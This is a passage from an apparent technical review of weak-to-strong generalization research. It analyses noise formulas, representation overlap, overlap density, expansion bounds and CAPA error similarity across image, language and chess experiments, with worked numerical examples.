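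The noise formula does not use the correct answers, so in a task where noise dominates, someone could forecast PGR from unlabelled examples, given a good estimate of the correlation dimension on those examples. The forecast's accuracy would depend on how well the formula's assumption holds that both models can express the truth almost perfectly. That assumption rules out Li and Cai's difficult cases, so the forecast doesn't contradict their work.

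### Tests on images and film reviews

Dong and colleagues then tested real models on three tasks. They used linear probes on image models to estimate people's ages from photographs and to sort coloured digits into low and high. To classify the sentiment of phrases from film reviews, they fine-tuned whole models. Four sizes of BERT supervised a larger language model, Electra, and the loss included the added confidence term. On all three tasks, PGR was higher when the correlation dimension was a smaller share of the supervisor's dimension.

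However, these correlation dimensions probably don't measure overlap. Two models' features don't share coordinates, so the twelfth feature of one image model has nothing to do with the twelfth of another. For the image models, the team connected the two sets of features with a random matrix, so the result doesn't depend on any real relationship between them.

The reported values match what chance would give. In the age task, the student's relevant features fill 443 of its 768 dimensions, so on average about 58% of a random direction's squared length lies in that space. For a ResNet-50 supervisor with 522 relevant dimensions, the correlation dimension expected by chance is 301.1, and the reported value is 301.06. The same calculation, dividing by the smaller of the two models' total feature counts, reproduces the other four supervisors' values to within 0.3.

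The share therefore depends on how many features each model has. It is about 87% for the two smallest ResNets and 58% for the three larger ones, so the test in effect compares small supervisors with large ones. The film-review task has a similar problem. Its features are gradients, one for each of a model's millions of parameters. The team compared 1% samples of these gradients from models whose parameters don't correspond to each other. The share fell from 1.2% for the smallest BERT to 0.2% for the largest, while unrelated spaces would give about 1.6% and 0.2%.

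In another test, which does not depend on measuring overlap, the team added random noise to the training labels, and PGR rose on all three tasks. This is good evidence that students remove label noise, as the formula predicts. Only the simulations give good support for the claim that students remove more noise when the models share fewer features. Kernels computed on the same examples, as in Xue and colleagues, would allow a proper test on real models, because they compare how the models relate examples to each other and need no common coordinates.

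### When sharing more helps and when it hurts

The two theories seem to conflict, because a better supervisor is one that covers more of the student's space under the shortfall theorem but one that shares less with the student under the noise formula. In the lecture slides *W2S*, Lei, one of Dong's co-authors, separates explanations based on approximation error, where the student has knowledge that the supervisor lacks, from those based on estimation error, where the student uses the same knowledge more efficiently. The slides put the shortfall theorem under approximation error, while the noise formula is about estimation error.

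Both can hold for the same student. Suppose the correct answers and the label noise each have a variance of 1, and two supervisors each have 200 relevant dimensions. Supervisor A can express 99% of the variation in the answers and shares 90 dimensions with the student, while supervisor B can express 90% and shares 10. As before, $d_s = 100$ and $N = 2{,}000$, and the student can express everything its supervisor misses. The table adds the part of the answers that each supervisor cannot express to the noise that the student inherits.

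| | 451 correct labels | 10,201 correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Student of A | 0.01 + 0.38 = 0.39 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| Student of B | 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18 | 0.10 + 0.00 = 0.10 |

With few labels, B produces the better student because A passes on most of its noise. With many labels, the noise is negligible and A is better because it can represent more of the answer. These calculations omit a correction for small $n$, which would raise B's first figure to at most 0.26. The ideal supervisor would cover the part of the student's space that matters for the task and have all its other features outside that space.

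Noise should therefore matter most when the supervisor could learn the task but correct labels are few or unreliable. Sentiment classification with a few hundred labelled reviews is probably one example. The supervisor's expressive limits should matter most when labels are plentiful and clear but the task is too hard for it. Chess with a tiny supervisor is the best example, since OpenAI's supervisors trained on 50,000 puzzles, each with a single listed answer. Competition mathematics with a small supervisor is probably similar.

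The shortfall theorem also suggests why PGR on chess fell as students grew. A larger student can express more of what the supervisor misses, so its ceiling rises. The weak labels contain nothing about that extra part, so the score of a student trained on them barely moves. This matches the flat accuracy curves. Ceilings also rise with size on language tasks, but PGR rose there too, so larger language students must have dropped more of their supervisors' errors or removed more noise.

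Reward modelling is harder to explain this way. Its labels are noisy, so by the noise formula a student should gain a lot if it shares few features with its supervisor, yet OpenAI's students gained little. Perhaps the models shared most of the relevant features, since they came from one family and had the same pretraining data. But the models used on the language tasks did too, so the overlap would have to be greater for comparing answers than for those tasks, which nobody seems to have measured. Alternatively, OpenAI may have trained the supervisors on enough comparisons to average out the noise, leaving only errors that more labels couldn't fix.

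An easy way to tell which source of error dominates a task is to train several supervisors on different samples of correct labels and compare their predictions on fresh examples. If the predictions differ a lot, much of the error is noise. If they are similar but often wrong, the error comes from something the supervisors have in common, such as missing features.

### Supervisors limited only by their size

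The randomness in a supervisor comes from its labels in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, but it can also come from its features. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, from October 2026, analyses supervisors trained on unlimited noise-free labels. Both models are two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer, so only the output weights are trained. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons, while the student has infinitely many.

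Such a student can express everything its supervisor can, so prolonged training removes the gain. By time $t$, the student has learned a fraction $1 - e^{-\psi t}$ of a pattern with strength $\psi$ in its kernel. At $t = 5$ it has learned 99% of a pattern of strength 1 but only 5% of one of strength 0.01. The supervisor's random errors lie mostly in low-strength patterns, near the limit of what the supervisor's neurons can represent, so for a time the student has learned the task but not yet the errors.

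A student's error can't go below the square of its supervisor's, and this result has a simple explanation when the task consists of a single pattern. If errors are scaled so that an untrained model has an error of 1, a supervisor with error $L$ reproduces a fraction $1 - L$ of the pattern and adds unrelated errors. Early stopping can remove the unrelated errors, but it can only shrink what is in the weak labels. At least a fraction $L$ of the pattern therefore stays missing, and squaring this gives a student error of at least $L^2$. In the worked case from the shortfall theorem, 0.4 becomes 0.16 by the same relation.

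The analysis also gives an example of two tasks with the same models and inputs but very different gains. The inputs have $d$ dimensions and the supervisor has about $d^3$ neurons, enough to learn patterns of degree 2 (roughly, those that depend on products of two inputs) but not of degree 4. One task is purely of degree 2. The other is the same except for a part of degree 4 that makes up about $1/d$ of the total. With $d = 100$ and constant factors ignored, the errors are as follows.

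| | Degree 2 only | With a little degree 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 1% | 2% |
| Best possible student's error | 0.01% | 1% |
| PGR | 99% | 50% |

The student can remove the supervisor's random errors in both tasks, but in the second task it gets no information about the degree-4 part. The two tasks would have nearly the same supervisor accuracy and the same representation overlap. The proofs assume that the random features behave like Gaussian ones. The simulations, with 8 to 28 input dimensions, agree closely with the formulas.

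### Does the theory survive full fine-tuning?

All these results assume fixed features, whereas OpenAI fine-tuned whole models. Xue and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both defend this assumption by citing earlier work, which found that fine-tuning often changes a large pretrained model so little that its output is almost a linear function of the changes to its parameters. The model then behaves like a linear head on fixed features. The features are the gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each parameter.

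This is a reasonable approximation, but it makes overlap harder to measure. Electra has about 110 million such features, enough to fit nearly any set of training labels. What the student can effectively express therefore depends on the regularization $c$, whose value for real fine-tuning is unknown. In the language-model experiment, the team tried values from 0.2 to 8. They also replaced gradients with the pretrained models' activations, which they describe as a simple heuristic. Activations from the last layer alone gave worse results.

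Fine-tuning also seems to change representations noticeably. In OpenAI's probe experiments, training on weak labels made correct answers easier to read from the student's final activations. This result rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which those activations are the fixed features, but not the version that uses gradients.

Li and Cai point out that nonlinear fine-tuning also breaks their results, which assume that a student trained on a mixture of two supervisors' labels is the same as that mixture of two separately trained students. One could test this assumption without correct labels by training one student on each supervisor's soft labels and a third on the average of the two sets of labels, all with squared error and the same settings. If the third student's predictions differed greatly from the average of the other two students' predictions, the linear approximation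 would fail for that task. The difference could well vary between tasks, since some need bigger changes to the model than others.

In other theories, the student's features change during training. In the analysis by Awano and Suzuki, the student's neurons turn towards the task's hidden direction during weak-to-strong training. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, the student is a two-layer network whose first layer is trained, so its initial features don't determine what it can express after training. For students like these, overlap measured before training could be very inaccurate, and the error would be largest on tasks where training changes the features most.

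The results from the 28 language models are the best evidence that fixed-feature theory remains useful under full fine-tuning, because a norm computed before any fine-tuning predicted the order of the students fairly well. They are weaker evidence for the shortfall theorem itself, since supervisors with generally better representations would probably produce better students under almost any theory. A stronger test would include the labels in the norm. Burns and colleagues' 22 language datasets all have correct labels, so one could calculate $\|P_s(I-P_w)y\|^2$ for one pair of models on each dataset, using the same constants throughout, and check whether it predicts how far the student falls short of its ceiling.

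## Examples that contain both easy and hard patterns

Measures of representation overlap describe a pair of models, and they can be identical for two tasks with very different gains. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) look for the difference in the training examples instead. They measure *overlap density*, the share of training examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the weak supervisor can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. Despite the similar name, overlap density is quite different from representation overlap. Two tasks that use the same film reviews can have different overlap densities, because the useful patterns in a review depend on the question the task asks about it.

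### How a supervisor can teach a pattern it cannot use

Suppose the task is to decide whether a film review is favourable. The phrase "a terrible film" is an easy pattern. The sentence "I checked my watch before the opening credits had finished" is a hard one, because it contains no obviously negative word. A review with both is an overlap example, and it teaches the student in three steps:

1. The supervisor correctly labels the review unfavourable because it recognises "terrible".
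2. The student trains on the review and its label. It can represent both sentences, so it also learns to connect the remark about the watch with unfavourable reviews.
3. On a new review that contains only the remark about the watch, the supervisor has to guess, but the student gets it right.

Only overlap reviews, which contain both the easy and the hard pattern, can teach the student the hard one. Easy-only reviews have good labels but contain nothing new for the student to learn. Hard-only reviews contain the new pattern, but the supervisor's labels for them are close to random. The number of useful examples of the hard pattern is therefore the number of overlap reviews, not the size of the training set.

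A higher density of examples with both patterns doesn't always mean a larger gain. Suppose all three models are right on 95% of the examples with an easy pattern. On examples with only a hard pattern, the supervisor is right 50% of the time, the student 90% and the ceiling 95%.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-only / overlap / hard-only | 30% / 40% / 30% | 10% / 85% / 5% |
| Supervisor | 81.5% | 92.8% |
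| Student | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| Ceiling | 95% | 95% |
| Gain over the supervisor | 12 points | 2 points |
| PGR | 89% | 89% |

Dataset B has about twice the overlap density of dataset A, but its gain in points is a sixth as large because it has few hard-only examples where the student can improve. PGR is the same for both because it depends only on how well the student learned the hard pattern. If the mechanism is right, overlap density should correlate more strongly with PGR than with the gain in points, and it should stop mattering once the student has enough overlap examples.

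### The expansion condition

The theory behind this relies on a condition that Lang and colleagues call expansion. It starts from a *neighbourhood*, a rule that assigns each example a set of similar ones, such as paraphrases of a text. Write $N(U)$ for all the neighbours of the examples in a set $U$. For two sets of examples $A$ and $B$, the data satisfy $(c, q)$-expansion if every subset $U$ of $B$ with $P(U|B) > q$ also satisfies

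$$P(N(U)\,|\,A) > c\,P(U\,|\,B)$$

In words, any large enough part of $B$ has neighbours that make up a comparably large part of $A$. For example, if $c$ is 0.9, the neighbours of any half of $B$ must make up more than 45% of $A$.

A student can correct its supervisor's mistakes if it is *robust*, meaning that it usually gives an example and its neighbours the same answer. Let $B$ be the examples with correct weak labels and $A$ the examples with wrong ones. The student learns the right answer on much of $B$, and if it is robust, it also gives the right answer on neighbouring examples in $A$, despite their weak labels.

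Shin and colleagues narrow the two sets. Their $B$ contains the correctly labelled overlap examples, and their $A$ contains the wrongly labelled hard-only examples. Their theorem limits the student's error on hard-only examples:

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; D_h + \varepsilon_2 - 2c\,\varepsilon_2\,(1 - D_o - r)$$

Here $\varepsilon_2$ is the supervisor's error on hard-only examples, and $D_h$ is the share of these examples on which the student and supervisor disagree. $D_o$ is the share of correctly labelled overlap examples on which they disagree, and $r$ is the share of those examples on which the student isn't robust.

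Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 40% of hard-only examples, $c$ is 0.9, and the student is robust everywhere and matches 95% of the correct overlap labels. By expansion, the student then corrects at least $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.95$, or 34.2%, of the hard-only examples. If it disagrees with the supervisor on 40% of the hard-only examples, the other 5.8% may be new mistakes. Its error is then at most $40 - 34.2 + 5.8 = 11.6\%$, which matches the formula.

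Overlap density doesn't appear in this formula. The constant $c$ describes how well overlap examples connect to hard-only ones, and both probabilities in its definition are shares within a set, so they don't depend on how many overlap examples the dataset has. That number matters only through a separate, informal argument that a student needs enough overlap examples to learn the hard pattern.

Lang and colleagues measured expansion on one real task, classifying IMDb film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that compared how often "incredible" and "horrible" appeared, and the student was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained text model.

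| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Rule's error | 11% | 33% |
| Limit on the student's error, from the theorem | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |

The student improved on the rule only where expansion was high. This is encouraging, but it compares only two classes, which also differ in how accurate the supervisor was. The measurement also used correct labels to find the rule's mistakes, paraphrases written partly by GPT-4, and many trained copies of the classifier, so it can help explain a gain but can't forecast one.

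### Finding the overlap examples

Real examples don't come marked as easy or hard, so Shin and colleagues estimate the groups in two steps.

The first step uses the supervisor's confidence, the probability it gives its top answer, to find hard-only examples. In the simplest version of the theory, a hard-only example has zeros in all the features the supervisor can see, so the supervisor outputs exactly 0.5. In practice, the algorithm sorts the confidence scores, splits them at a change point where their statistical properties shift, and treats every example below the split as hard-only.

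The second step separates overlap examples from easy-only ones by their similarity to the hard-only group. Suppose the first coordinate of an example represents its easy pattern and the second its hard pattern. An easy-only example might then be (2, 0), an overlap example (2, 1.5) and a hard-only example (0, 1.5). The inner product with the hard-only example is 0 for the easy-only example and 2.25 for the overlap example. Each remaining example's score is its largest absolute inner product with any hard-only example, and a second change point separates high scores from low ones.

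For the experiments on real data, the team tried several measures and chose the cosine similarity between activations in a network's last layer, instead of inner products between inputs. A linear probe leaves the student's activations unchanged, so with probes, overlap density can be calculated before the student is trained and without correct labels beyond those that trained the supervisor. This is the basic requirement for a forecast, and misfit and error structure don't meet it.

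The first step is the least reliable, because a supervisor can be confidently wrong. If it systematically misclassifies sarcastic reviews with high confidence, the algorithm will treat them as examples with an easy pattern. Burns and colleagues found that their supervisors' confidence was typically a good guide to their accuracy, so this may not happen often with small language models. Also, a change-point method set to find one split will return one even if the scores don't form two groups.

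### Experiments on 28 datasets

In their language experiments, Shin and colleagues used 19 datasets from EleutherAI's collection, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and a linear probe on Llama 3 8B as the student. They ran their algorithm on the weakly labelled examples, then built training sets in which the share of overlap examples ranged from 0% to 100%.

They did the same for nine datasets from WRENCH, a benchmark for learning from combinations of imperfect labelling rules, with tasks such as spotting spam and classifying reviews. The supervisor there was Snorkel, a statistical model that merges the rules' votes into one label, and the student was a small four-layer network.

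The student's lead over the supervisor generally grew with the share of overlap examples. The same broad pattern appeared, with noisier results, when XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, replaced the small neural network. It also appeared when XGBoost was trained on overlap examples that the neural network had picked out. This suggests that overlap is at least partly a property of the data, not just of one student.

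The team describes three regimes:

- In the low-overlap regime, the dataset has too few overlap examples, or the algorithm identifies them too poorly, and the student does worse than its supervisor.
- In the medium regime, the student matches its supervisor or does slightly better.
- In the high regime, it approaches the ceiling.

These definitions depend mostly on results, so density alone doesn't determine a dataset's regime. They also make the theory hard to refute, because a poor result on a dataset with many apparent overlap examples can always be attributed to failed detection. The table shows the detected density of some of the language datasets, calculated from the team's average counts over 20 runs.

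| Dataset | Task | Easy-only | Overlap | Hard-only | Examples in each training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | Do two similarly worded sentences mean the same? | 36% | 13% | 51% | 663 |
| ANLI-R2 | Does one text follow from another? | 35% | 28% | 37% | 1,404 |
| Anthropic HH | Which chatbot answer is better? | 6% | 40% | 55% | 1,976 |
| SciQ | School science | 17% | 46% | 37% | 2,240 |
| CosmosQA | Commonsense | 12% | 48% | 40% | 2,376 |
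| BoolQ | Questions about a passage | 19% | 50% | 30% | 1,483 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 20% | 63% | 18% | 1,876 |
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 6% | 72% | 22% | 568 |
| Amazon Polarity | Sentiment of product reviews | 15% | 77% | 8% | 1,150 |

Of the 19 datasets, PAWS has the lowest overlap density and Amazon Polarity the highest. To vary the share of overlap examples from 0% to 100% while keeping the training set the same size, the researchers apparently limited it to the size of the smaller group, either the overlap examples or the rest. A student on PAWS therefore trained on only 663 of the 5,000 available examples. If it did badly, the cause could as easily be too little data as too little overlap.

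A more serious problem is that changing the share of overlap examples also changes the quality of the labels. On Anthropic HH, about 90% of the examples outside the overlap group are hard-only, meaning the supervisor was unsure of them. A training set with no overlap examples has mostly these doubtful labels, while a set with only overlap examples has none. Students would probably do better on the second set even if hard patterns had no effect. On Amazon Polarity, only about 35% of the non-overlap examples are hard-only, so this advantage should be smaller.

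There is some evidence that the supervisor's confidence doesn't fully explain the gains. Burns and colleagues trained students only on the labels their supervisors were most confident about, which helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate but not once they reached 70–80%. However, this method also discarded most of the data. A cleaner test would compare overlap examples with easy-only ones, since the supervisor is confident about both, and match the two sets for label accuracy.

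So far, only synthetic data provide that comparison. Shin and colleagues generated examples with 20 easy and 20 hard features and hid the hard ones from the supervisor. Adding overlap examples, which contain both easy and hard patterns, improved the student mainly on hard-only test examples, as the mechanism predicts. Adding easy-only or hard-only examples instead produced no gain. The result was also fairly sensitive to errors in detecting overlap examples. Students needed many more examples when some of the supposed overlap examples were hard-only, and did much worse when 30% or more were easy-only.

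### Natural density and the gain

In conference slides, Shin and colleagues call the extent of overlap "predictive" of weak-to-strong generalization. Their experiments support this when they artificially vary the share of overlapping examples within one dataset. Predicting which tasks yield large gains would require a correlation between datasets' natural overlap density and their gains, and the team reports no such correlation.

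SciQ, CosmosQA and BoolQ allow a rough check. With GPT-2 as supervisor, Qwen-14B's PGR fell from 46% on SciQ to 4% on BoolQ, with CosmosQA in between. The detected densities are almost the same, and the small differences are in the opposite direction to the PGR ranking. The check is weak, because the models and the type of training differ, and a different supervisor would find different examples easy. But the PGR ranking was the same under two supervisors, so a property of the data that explains it should show up here too.

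Preference data don't have an unusually low density either. Anthropic HH has a density of 40%, a little below the median of 46% for the 19 datasets but above the commonsense tests HellaSwag, PIQA and SocialIQA. That figure would probably be lower if low density were the reason reward modelling did so badly at OpenAI, although OpenAI used its own data and models.

Gains in points are even less likely to follow natural density. Across the 19 datasets, the rank correlation between the overlap share and the hard-only share is about −0.8, partly because the three shares add up to 100%. Datasets with many overlap examples therefore tend to have few examples on which the student can improve. If the supervisor is at chance on hard-only examples and matches the student on the rest, the largest possible gain is about 4 points on Amazon Polarity and 25 on PAWS.

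Density may be more useful for choosing data within one task. Shin and colleagues suppose that someone can draw unlabelled examples from several sources and wants the source with the most overlap. Their algorithm samples each source once, then repeatedly picks the source $s$ with the highest value of

$$\text{estimated density of } s + \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n_s}}$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $n_s$ is how often it has already picked that source. The second term keeps it from neglecting a source after one unlucky sample. On Amazon Polarity and DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues, students trained on the selected data did better than students trained on random samples. The team had built the two sources to have densities of 90% and 10%, however, which is a much easier choice than real sources are likely to offer. Shin (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through a Data-Centric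 Lens*, goes as far as to suggest putting the choice of data source "above all else".

### A proof in which the student learns its features

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that gradient descent can produce this mechanism in a small network. Each input has two signal parts and one noise part. Each signal is either easy or hard, so an example can be easy-only, hard-only or mixed, as in the account by Shin and colleagues.

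The supervisor is a linear model, so it can learn an easy signal, which always points the same way for a given class. A hard signal appears as $\nu$ in some examples of a class and as $-\nu$ in others, so any linear weight that raises the class score for one lowers it for the other. The supervisor is therefore right on exactly half of the hard-only examples, whatever its weights. The student has a nonlinear layer, so it can use separate groups of neurons for $\nu$ and $-\nu$.

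The proof requires mixed examples to outnumber hard-only ones by a constant factor. The wrong labels on hard-only examples push the student away from the hard signal, so the correct labels on mixed examples have to outweigh them. When data are scarce, the student outperforms its supervisor if

$$\frac{n\,p_b^2\,\|\nu\|^4}{\sigma^4 d}$$

is above some constant, where $n$ is the number of weak labels, $p_b$ the share of mixed examples, $\|\nu\|$ the strength of the hard signal, $\sigma$ the noise level and $d$ the dimension. Below a similar constant, the student's error stays at or above 12% of the share of hard-only examples. Halving the share of mixed examples therefore quadruples the number of weak labels needed, whereas simply counting overlap examples would suggest twice as many.

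In the paper's simulation, 40% of the examples were easy-only, 30% were mixed and 30% were hard-only. The supervisor scored 85.1%, almost exactly what it would get by guessing on the hard-only examples and getting the rest right. With 75 weak labels, the quantity above is about 0.5, and the student performed about as well as its supervisor. With 2,000 weak labels, it is 13.5, and the student did better.

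With 20,000 labels, the student became nearly perfect early in training and then got worse. The paper's explanation is that once the student has learned both signals, it fits the correctly labelled examples well, so they have little influence on its weights. The wrongly labelled hard-only examples still produce large errors, so they then dominate training, and the student starts to unlearn the hard signal.

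This theory suggests using the ratio of overlap to hard-only examples instead of density. But the ratio doesn't explain the differences in gain between the language datasets either. The detected ratio is highest on BoolQ, where the gain was smallest, at 1.7, compared with 1.3 on SciQ and 1.2 on CosmosQA.

The paper also tested a modified version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each input was a pair of digits that were both even or both odd, and the task was to say which. Digits from 4 to 9 were dimmed to 2% of their brightness, which made them the hard signals. The student trailed its supervisor by 1.4 points with 500 weak labels, then led by 2.4 with 1,000, 2.0 with 1,500, 0.8 with 2,000 and 0.7 with 2,500. This rise and fall matches the theory, but the student's scores varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, so the pattern could easily be chance. The share of mixed examples was the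 same throughout, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of density.

### Training only on easy examples

Burns and colleagues came close to isolating the student's half of the mechanism by training models on easy examples with correct labels and testing them on harder ones. If easy examples often contain hard patterns too, the models should do well on the harder examples.

Chess puzzles have difficulty ratings based on how people do on them. Researchers trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and compared them with untrained models. The trained models did clearly better on the test set as a whole, even with the lowest cutoff. They often improved on puzzles rated well above the cutoff, up to about 1500 or higher, but not on puzzles rated 2000 or more.

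Language questions have no such ratings, so the team defined a question's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that consistently answers it correctly after training on correct labels. They then trained models on questions up to a given difficulty, always using the same number of examples. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder questions, but large models trained only on easy questions often did well.

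The language and chess tests are not equivalent. The language models were scored on their whole test set, and the chess models also did well on theirs. The chess models failed only on the hardest puzzles, and this language experiment has no matching subset. The results therefore don't show that easy examples teach hard patterns in language tasks but not in chess.

Another language experiment did test on harder questions, as rated by GPT-4, and the preliminary results were good. But GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as harder, and some of those may be easier for small models because they give more context. If the difficulty scores are noisy, the "easy" training set contains some hard questions, which would make the results look better than they are.

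### Does chess have fewer linking examples?

Language tasks plausibly have more examples that contain both easy and hard patterns than chess does. A long film review usually gives several independent clues to the same verdict, so obvious words and subtle remarks often occur together. A chess puzzle has one correct move. If "capture a piece with check" solves an easy puzzle, the position may contain nothing that helps with a puzzle whose solution is a quiet move. Small supervisors also solve few puzzles, so few of the positions that contain a hard pattern get a correct label. A larger supervisor would find easy patterns in some puzzles that have only hard patterns for a smaller one, turning them into overlap examples. This fits the finding that PGR on chess rose with supervisor size.

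The models may have failed on the hardest puzzles for other reasons. These puzzles may require calculating several moves ahead, which a language model that writes its move immediately may be unable to do, whatever it trains on. Training on easy puzzles may also have taught the models to prefer obvious moves. In either case, a shortage of examples that link easy and hard patterns would not be the main problem.

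Shin and colleagues leave generative tasks, in which a model writes its answer instead of choosing a class, to future work. Chess in OpenAI's format is one such task. Their detection algorithm could be adapted to it by using the probability that the supervisor gives its preferred move as its confidence. But a density estimated this way would be hard to compare with one from language questions with two possible answers, where confidence never falls below 50%.

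A more direct test would use Lichess's puzzle themes, such as forks and pins. One could train one copy of a large model on correctly labelled easy forks and another on the same number of easy puzzles with no fork, then test both on forks rated 2000 or higher. If the first copy did much better, that would show that easy puzzles contain patterns that carry over to hard ones, and one could then count how many such puzzles a weak supervisor labels correctly. If neither copy beat an untrained one, repeating the comparison with hard forks as training data would show whether the model can learn to solve them at all.

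## Similarity of mistakes before training

Shin and colleagues did not report whether datasets with a naturally high overlap density also have large gains. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports a similar comparison for a different quantity, the similarity between the students' mistakes and their supervisor's. The team kept the pair of models fixed, varied the task, and checked whether students gained more on tasks where the mistakes were less similar. They expected larger gains there because a supervisor that gets different questions right has more to teach. They call what it can teach *complementary knowledge*.

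### A score for similar mistakes

Counting how often two models agree is not enough, because accurate models agree a lot anyway. If two models are each right on 90% of two-way questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they still agree on 82% of the questions. The team's score, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA, written $\kappa_p$), corrects for this:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

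Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement we would expect from two models with the same accuracies and unrelated mistakes. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative score means they agree less often.

Suppose a supervisor answers 80 of 100 two-choice questions correctly, and the student answers 75 correctly before weak-to-strong training. The table shows two ways their answers could overlap.

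| | Unrelated mistakes | Similar mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 65 |
| Only the supervisor right | 20 | 15 |
| Only the student right | 15 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 65% | 75% |
| CAPA | 0 | 0.29 |

Chance agreement is $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 65\%$ in both columns, so the second score is $(0.75 - 0.65)/(1 - 0.65) = 0.29$.

With unrelated mistakes, the supervisor could correct the student on five more questions, but it also gives wrong labels to five more questions that the student had right. As long as the two accuracies stay fixed, these numbers always rise by the same amount, so the student benefits from less similar mistakes only if it accepts the supervisor's corrections more readily than its errors.

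The full version of CAPA uses the models' probabilities instead of single answers. Observed agreement on a question is then the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. If the supervisor gives option A a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.6, that is $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$. For two-way questions, the algebra simplifies to

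$$\kappa_p = \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(p_1, p_2)}{\bar p_1 + \bar p_2 - 2\bar p_1 \bar p_2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer, and $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are their averages over all questions. The score is positive when the two models tend to do badly on the same questions. It is about 0 if either model is simply guessing, whatever the other one does.

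### Twelve pairs of models on fifteen tasks

The experiment uses EleutherAI's published code and 15 of OpenAI's language datasets, converted to questions with two possible answers. Each of four supervisors with one to three billion parameters taught three students with seven to nine billion, for 12 pairs and 180 training runs. Each supervisor learned from about 5,000 correct labels, and each student from about 5,000 weak labels. The loss included the added confidence term, so this is not naive fine-tuning.

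Before weak-to-strong training, the team fitted only a classification head to each student and measured its accuracy as a starting score. They calculated CAPA between this student and the supervisor on 1,000 validation questions. After training, they measured the gain on 5,000 test questions as the student's accuracy minus its starting score.

Across all the runs, similarity and gain had a correlation of −0.85. The correlation was also strongly negative within every pair. Each pair's figure below comes from 15 datasets.

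| Supervisor | Gemma 2 9B student | Qwen2.5 7B student | Llama 3.1 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.84 | −0.87 | −0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.81 | −0.92 | −0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.89 | −0.91 | −0.76 |
| Phi-2 | −0.87 | −0.94 | −0.69 |

This correlation is the most direct evidence we have on why gains differ between tasks. It covers all 12 pairs, including the three in which supervisor and student come from the same developer, and the team measured similarity before the student saw any weak labels. CAPA ranged from about 0 to 0.35, and the gain from about −5 to 30 points. Simpler similarity scores gave nearly the same result. Error consistency, which ignores probabilities, had a correlation of −0.82 with the gain, and a score based on the distance between the two models' probabilities had a correlation of −0.77.

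The team also found that similarity depends mostly on the task and varies little between pairs of models on the same dataset. This is encouraging for anyone looking for a property of tasks that explains the differences in gains, but it means that the results from the 12 pairs largely repeat the same 15 measurements.

### How much of this is the accuracy gap?

The gain in this experiment is neither the student's lead over the supervisor nor PGR. It splits into two parts:

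$$\text{student} - \text{start} = (\text{supervisor} - \text{start}) + (\text{student} - \text{supervisor})$$

On average, students improved by 7.4 points from a starting score of 75.1%. The first 4.1 points brought them level with their supervisors, and the other 3.3 put them ahead. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 46%, close to the "about half" that OpenAI reported for language tasks.

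Differences in starting accuracy could produce a strong correlation between similarity and gains on their own. A student that starts by guessing has a CAPA of about 0 with any supervisor and the most room to improve, while a student that starts at 95% can improve by at most 5 points. Tasks where untrained students score near chance would then show low similarity and large gains, even if the supervisor's particular mistakes made no difference.

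The team checked for this by controlling for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, and the correlation fell from −0.85 to −0.35. Squaring these correlations shows that similarity accounts for about 72% of the variation in the gain before the adjustment, and about 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained.

The two correlations also tell us how well the accuracy gap predicts the gain by itself. If $s$ is similarity, $g$ the gain and $d$ the accuracy gap, the adjusted correlation is

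$$r_{sg\cdot d} = \frac{r_{sg} - r_{sd}\,r_{gd}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sd}^2)(1 - r_{gd}^2)}}$$

After substituting −0.85 and −0.35, the equation still has two unknowns, but it has a solution only if $r_{gd}$ and $r_{sd}$ both have absolute values of at least about 0.82. The difference between the supervisor's accuracy and the student's starting accuracy would therefore predict this kind of gain nearly as well as CAPA does, and possibly better.

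The adjusted figure of −0.35 is more useful here. It applies to both the improvement on the starting score and the lead over the supervisor, because the two differ only by a constant once the accuracy gap is fixed. It suggests that students gain a larger lead over their supervisors on tasks with less similar mistakes, but that the effect is modest. Adding similarity to a linear forecast that already uses the accuracy gap would reduce its typical error by only about 6%.

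None of this gives the correlation with PGR, which could even rank tasks in the opposite order. Take two invented tasks.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 55% | 85% |
| Supervisor | 75% | 86% |
| Student after training | 77% | 90% |
| Ceiling | 90% | 92% |
| Improvement on starting score | 22 points | 5 points |
| Gain over the supervisor | 2 points | 4 points |
| PGR | 13% | 67% |

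Task A is very successful by the experiment's measure but close to a failure by PGR. The 180 runs already include a supervisor, a student and a ceiling for every dataset, so correlating similarity with PGR would need no new training.

### How many independent results are there?

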